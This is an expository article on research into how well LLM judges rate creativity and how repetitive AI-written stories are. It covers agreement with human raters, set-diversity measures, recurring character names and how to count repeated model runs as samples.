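On some tasks, software scores creativity well. *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* (Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings with scores from three systems, using almost 50,000 answers to a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for CLAUS, a model fine-tuned on such answers in 12 languages, and 0.55 for GPT-4, which was given only a short definition of creativity. It was 0.66 for OCSAI, which was fine-tuned on 27,000 human-rated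 answers. In four of the five datasets with at least three human raters, OCSAI and GPT-4 each followed the panel's overall opinion at least as well as the weakest human rater did.

Saretzki and colleagues conclude that a model might replace one human rater, but not a whole panel. Even that may be too optimistic for stories. People make different errors, which partly cancel out when researchers average several raters, but models may all make the same ones. In the experiment with the reasoning models, all five configurations of the judge were biased in the same direction, and combining them only made the result more consistent.

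The answers about bricks and spoons were also short and all by people, with little polished prose to mislead a judge. Similarly, in Sui and colleagues' comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the three human collections in the expected order, with *The New Yorker* well ahead of the curated amateurs and the story website last. LLM judges therefore seem more dependable when all the texts have the same kind of author, and least dependable on whether people or models write better, which is the question most of these studies ask.

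Saakyan and colleagues found that, on a new set of texts, an LLM judge's novelty ratings matched expert writers' preferences better than a metric based on word sequences did. But current models struggled to spot expressions that didn't fit their context, the fault the professional writers found in the most unusual phrases.

Consistency also needs checking. Saretzki and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores could change over time and with the number of answers it scored at once. Companies also update commercial models without notice, so another team may be unable to reproduce a score a year later. Although GPT-4 could give scores from 10 to 50, it mostly used a few round numbers such as 10, 15, 20 and 30, so a finer scale doesn't guarantee finer judgments.

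Before relying on a judge, researchers can have people rate a sample of the same human and model stories. They should then calculate how well the judge agrees with these readers on the human stories and on the model stories separately, and check whether the judge and the readers find a similar score gap between the two. They also need to repeat the check when the models change, because the judge may not agree with readers about the new models' stories even if it did about the earlier ones.

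## Does judging one text at a time miss a difference in variety?

In most of these experiments, readers score single stories or choose between two, so the results don't show how much a model's stories resemble one another. A model that reuses one good idea can win most comparisons, because each reader sees the idea only once or twice.

Suppose three members of an evening class each write a ghost story, one AI model writes three, and a reader scores each story out of five.

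| Story | Written by | What happens | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person | A dead aunt keeps paying the electricity bill | Joan, Ravi | 5 |
| B | Person | A goalkeeper sees his late father in the crowd | Mick, Des | 3 |
| C | Person | A lift stops at a floor that burned down | Ola, Kim | 2 |
| D | Model | A widow in an old house hears her husband's piano | Eleanor, Thomas | 4 |
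| E | Model | A widower in an old house finds his wife's letters | Eleanor, Thomas | 4 |
| F | Model | A daughter in an old house finds her mother's diary | Eleanor, Clara | 4 |

The model's stories have a higher average score than the human stories and beat them in six of the nine possible pairings. But an editor filling an anthology would probably take only one of the model's stories, because they are so similar.

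Researchers measure this kind of variety, called set diversity, in several ways. The commonest uses embeddings:

set diversity = 1 − average similarity between stories written from the same prompt

If the three human pairs have similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the human set scores 0.6. If the model pairs have similarities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the model set scores 0.2. Researchers can also count themes (three against one here), repeated phrases, or names. For names, a useful figure is the chance that two characters picked at random share one. If N is the total number of characters and c is the number with a given name:

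chance of a shared name = sum of c × (c − 1) over all names / (N × (N − 1))

The model's six characters are three Eleanors, two Thomases and a Clara, so the chance that two of them picked at random share a name is (6 + 2 + 0) / 30, or 27 per cent. For the human stories the chance is zero.

Each measure can be misleading. Renaming every character would reduce the model's 27 per cent to zero, even though its three stories would still have the same plot. Embeddings reflect wording as well as plot, so paraphrasing can raise the score. A diverse set of stories can also be bad, since three stories that ignore the brief can differ a great deal.

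### Borrowed ideas

The best-known experiment on variety is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), which used GPT-4, a model that is now very old. In it, 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five.

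Another 600 people judged six stories each, answering three rounds of questions about every story in a fixed order. They first rated its novelty, its usefulness (roughly, whether it could become a publishable book) and qualities such as how enjoyable it was. They then guessed how likely it was that an AI had written the story. Finally, they learned whether the writer had used AI and said who should own the story. This order is safer, provided that people rate all six stories before they guess about any of them.

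Stories by writers who could ask an AI for five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. For writers who could ask for one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 per cent. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on a separate creativity test.

The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases were about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. People still wrote every story, so the experiment shows only the effect of borrowing a starting point from a model.

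### One person in a chain of AIs

Li and colleagues tested how much variety remains when a model does most of the work, and whether one person can restore it. Each story went through a chain of six stages: plan, write, review, revise, review again, revise again. A different person or a fresh run of GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. Some chains were all human, some were all AI, and in four other groups people did one kind of job and AI did the rest. Each group had about 24 chains, spread over the same four prompts. The 333 participants contributed to 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions separately, and four lay readers rated each one.

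The all-AI stories averaged 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for the all-human ones, but they scored lower for diversity, at 0.19 compared with 0.53. Two AI chains, for example, independently wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. From the same prompt, one human chain wrote about an AI happily waking up and another about scientists who feared one would wake up.

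For the mixed chains, the diversity of the final versions depended on which job the person had.

| The person's job | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.214 |
| Writing the draft | 0.278 |
| Planning | 0.358 |
| Revising | 0.401 |

(The paper attaches the 0.401 to reviewing in one sentence, but its other results make clear that it belongs to revising.)

Planners mattered much more than reviewers, who barely mattered because the AI revisers mostly ignored their advice. Li and colleagues had another model, Grok 4.6, label the changes made at each stage of the all-AI and all-human chains. Paraphrasing made up 44 per cent of the AI's changes and adding detail another 10 per cent, while people more often deleted or transformed parts of the plot. Because the AI mainly rewords what it receives, it will leave a human plan largely intact.

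The researchers recommend human planners because adding them raised diversity without lowering creativity. The gain in diversity is clear, but the evidence that creativity didn't fall is weaker. The only clear difference in creativity involving a mixed chain was that stories with human reviewers scored higher than all-human stories. The chains with human revisers had the lowest average of the four mixed groups, 4.54, but were not clearly below the all-AI chains. With so few chains per group, human planners could have lowered creativity somewhat without the study detecting it.

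Some of the human variety also came from people straying from the task. One person answered a prompt about an AI with a draft about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next person reinterpreted the scene as an AI's first experience of having a body, and the creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75. Across the all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the first draft and the last revision, and part of that fall was probably an improvement.

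### The same plots and the same names

The models in those two experiments are old, but newer ones repeat themselves too. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared 10 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with amateur writers on Reddit. For each of 44 prompts, it used two human stories of 200 to 300 words and two stories by each model. The basic question was which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third.

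Two groups of annotators answered this question for 100 trios of stories and agreed 86 per cent of the time. For the other trios, GPT-5 broke each story down into themes, actions and outcomes, and a program compared the embeddings of these parts. The program's answers matched the annotators' 82 per cent of the time.

When the third story was human, the program picked another human story over a model's only 30.8 per cent of the time, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's than to another person's. This can happen when the model's story falls between the human ones. If two human stories lie at 0 and 10 on a line and the model's lies at 5, each human story is nearer to the model's than to the other. The researchers likewise conclude that leading models converge on a generic, average plot. When the third story came from a model, that model's other story was usually the closer one,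 in 80 to 90 per cent of cases for most of the models.

Models repeat themselves heavily when they are given less guidance. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave four models five versions of the request "Write a story", 1,000 times each, in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 per cent, a character called Elias in 26.5 per cent, Mara in 16.7 per cent and Elara in 13.1 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 56 per cent of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The word "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels.

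The researchers looked for the cause in the training data of OLMo 3, an open model. They found few lighthouses in the web text, and only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data (the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant) contained any of the 11 words. So the models aren't simply copying what is common. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves harmless stories like these. They also had no human stories written from the same bare request, so they can't say whether people would be less repetitive.

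Models sometimes reuse the same pair of names. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked models for fictional experts, co-authors and protagonists. When asked 30 times for a pair, Claude Sonnet 4 used both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23 per cent of its answers, while Sonnet 4.6 never did. When asked for a single expert, Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne 93 per cent of the time. Vasquez and Chen are also recurring protagonists in the work of one pen name with 88 books on Amazon. A reader who has seen the pair before may recognise a model's story in a test that is meant to be blind.

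Telling a model to avoid its most common character names only partly solves the problem. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. With no special instructions, two randomly chosen characters from the same model shared a name 7.3 per cent of the time. Telling each model to avoid its 20 most common names cut this to about 1.6 per cent, but other names became common instead, such as Hemlock for one of Google's Gemma models. The share of English characters with a real first name also fell from 52 to 20 per cent, because the models started inventing names.

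In a better method, the model wrote the story with blanks for the names and then suggested five sets of names, while a program rejected any that had already appeared too often. This reduced the figure to 0.4 per cent. The researchers don't claim that it varied the plots.

### One writer or sixty?

If a researcher prompts one model 60 times and compares the results with stories by 60 people, each side has 60 stories. Whether to count the model as one writer or 60 depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

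If each run starts in a new conversation, 60 runs of one model with the same prompt and settings are 60 separate observations for a conclusion about that model, prompt and settings, but close to one observation for a conclusion about models in general. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, notes that runs of the same model share its training and parameters, so treating them as independent participants exaggerates the sample size and makes the margin of error too small. The companion guide, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), advises planning studies around the number of independent units, such as distinct prompts, instead of the number of outputs.

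The standard formula for clustered data shows how much this matters. If a researcher runs one model m times, and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between models, the runs are worth:

equivalent number of models = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each combination. The choice of model accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in originality, the prompt for 36, the combination of the two for 12 and repeated runs for 11. If the prompt stays the same, 64 points of variation remain, and 53 of them (41 plus 12) lie between models, a share (ρ) of 0.83. Sixty runs of one model then give as much information about models in general as one run each from 1.2 models.

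Stories may differ more between runs than the results of Haase and colleagues suggest, partly because they averaged originality over a whole list of ideas, which smooths out differences. But even if ρ were only 0.5, the 60 runs would give about as much information as single runs of two independent models. The 2024 study of five-sentence stories avoided the problem by using 60 different models, though some came from the same developers and were probably not fully independent.

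Comparing the variety of stories from 60 people and 60 runs of a model is also a mismatch. The people have 60 different lives to draw on, while the runs are more like 60 first drafts by one author with no memory of the others. One person asked for 60 ghost stories would repeat themselves too, so a fair test of whether a model is less varied than a person would need a set of stories by one person. None of the experiments in this section collected such a set. Comparing 60 people with 60 runs does make sense for studying what happens to the supply of stories if 60 people each ask the same model for one instead of writing their own.

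### Can different models or settings restore the variety?

Using several models adds less variety than it would if they wrote independently. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave psychologists' creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers, all from before 2025. On the test that asks for unusual uses of objects, the average distance was 0.738 between two people's answers and 0.459 between two models' answers. When the researchers compared only one-word uses, the distances were 0.850 and 0.708. That gap is about half the original, so some of the similarity probably came from how the models phrased their answers. In the newer experiment with Reddit stories, annotators judged one model's story to be closer to a different model's than to a person's 91 per cent of the time.

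Changing the instructions has a modest effect. Wenger and Kenett told the models to be bold and promised them $200 for the highest score, which raised the distance to 0.576. Telling them to be bland and soulless also raised it, to 0.492, so part of the gain may come simply from giving an unusual instruction. D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. Raising the temperature had little effect except on a model that had been through only the first step of post-training.

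Li and colleagues first used a temperature of 0.5 and the same random seed for every call, which tends to reduce diversity. So they repeated the all-AI chains with a temperature of 1 and new seeds, and separately with a different made-up persona for each run. Both changes increased diversity, but neither raised it to the human level.

Material from outside the model, such as a human plan, increased variety most in these experiments. Many people bring their own characters and plots when they use these programs, so experiments that give every run the same short prompt probably exaggerate how alike AI stories are in practice.

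### Who would notice?

If a model writes many similar novels, the similarity doesn't affect someone who reads only one of them, but repetition within that novel can. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' baseline stories, two characters shared a first name in 4.3 per cent of the stories that had at least two named characters.

Variety matters more to people who read a lot from the same source. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes one ChatGPT user who had more than 900 conversations in eleven months, most of them asking for fiction. This user often repeated similar requests, so they presumably welcomed some of the sameness. A magazine editor who received 200 submissions about lighthouse keepers would not, nor would a reader who bought ten fantasy novels a year and found a character named Elara in half of them.

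If a model keeps naming its characters Elara, its tenth story can seem worse than its first even if it is just as well written. Ratings of single stories by new readers may therefore overstate how much regular readers would like the model's work. Researchers could test this by giving each reader ten stories from one source and seeing whether scores fall faster for the model's stories than for the human ones. They could also ask readers to choose between two anthologies, one by ten people and one by a model, instead of between two stories.
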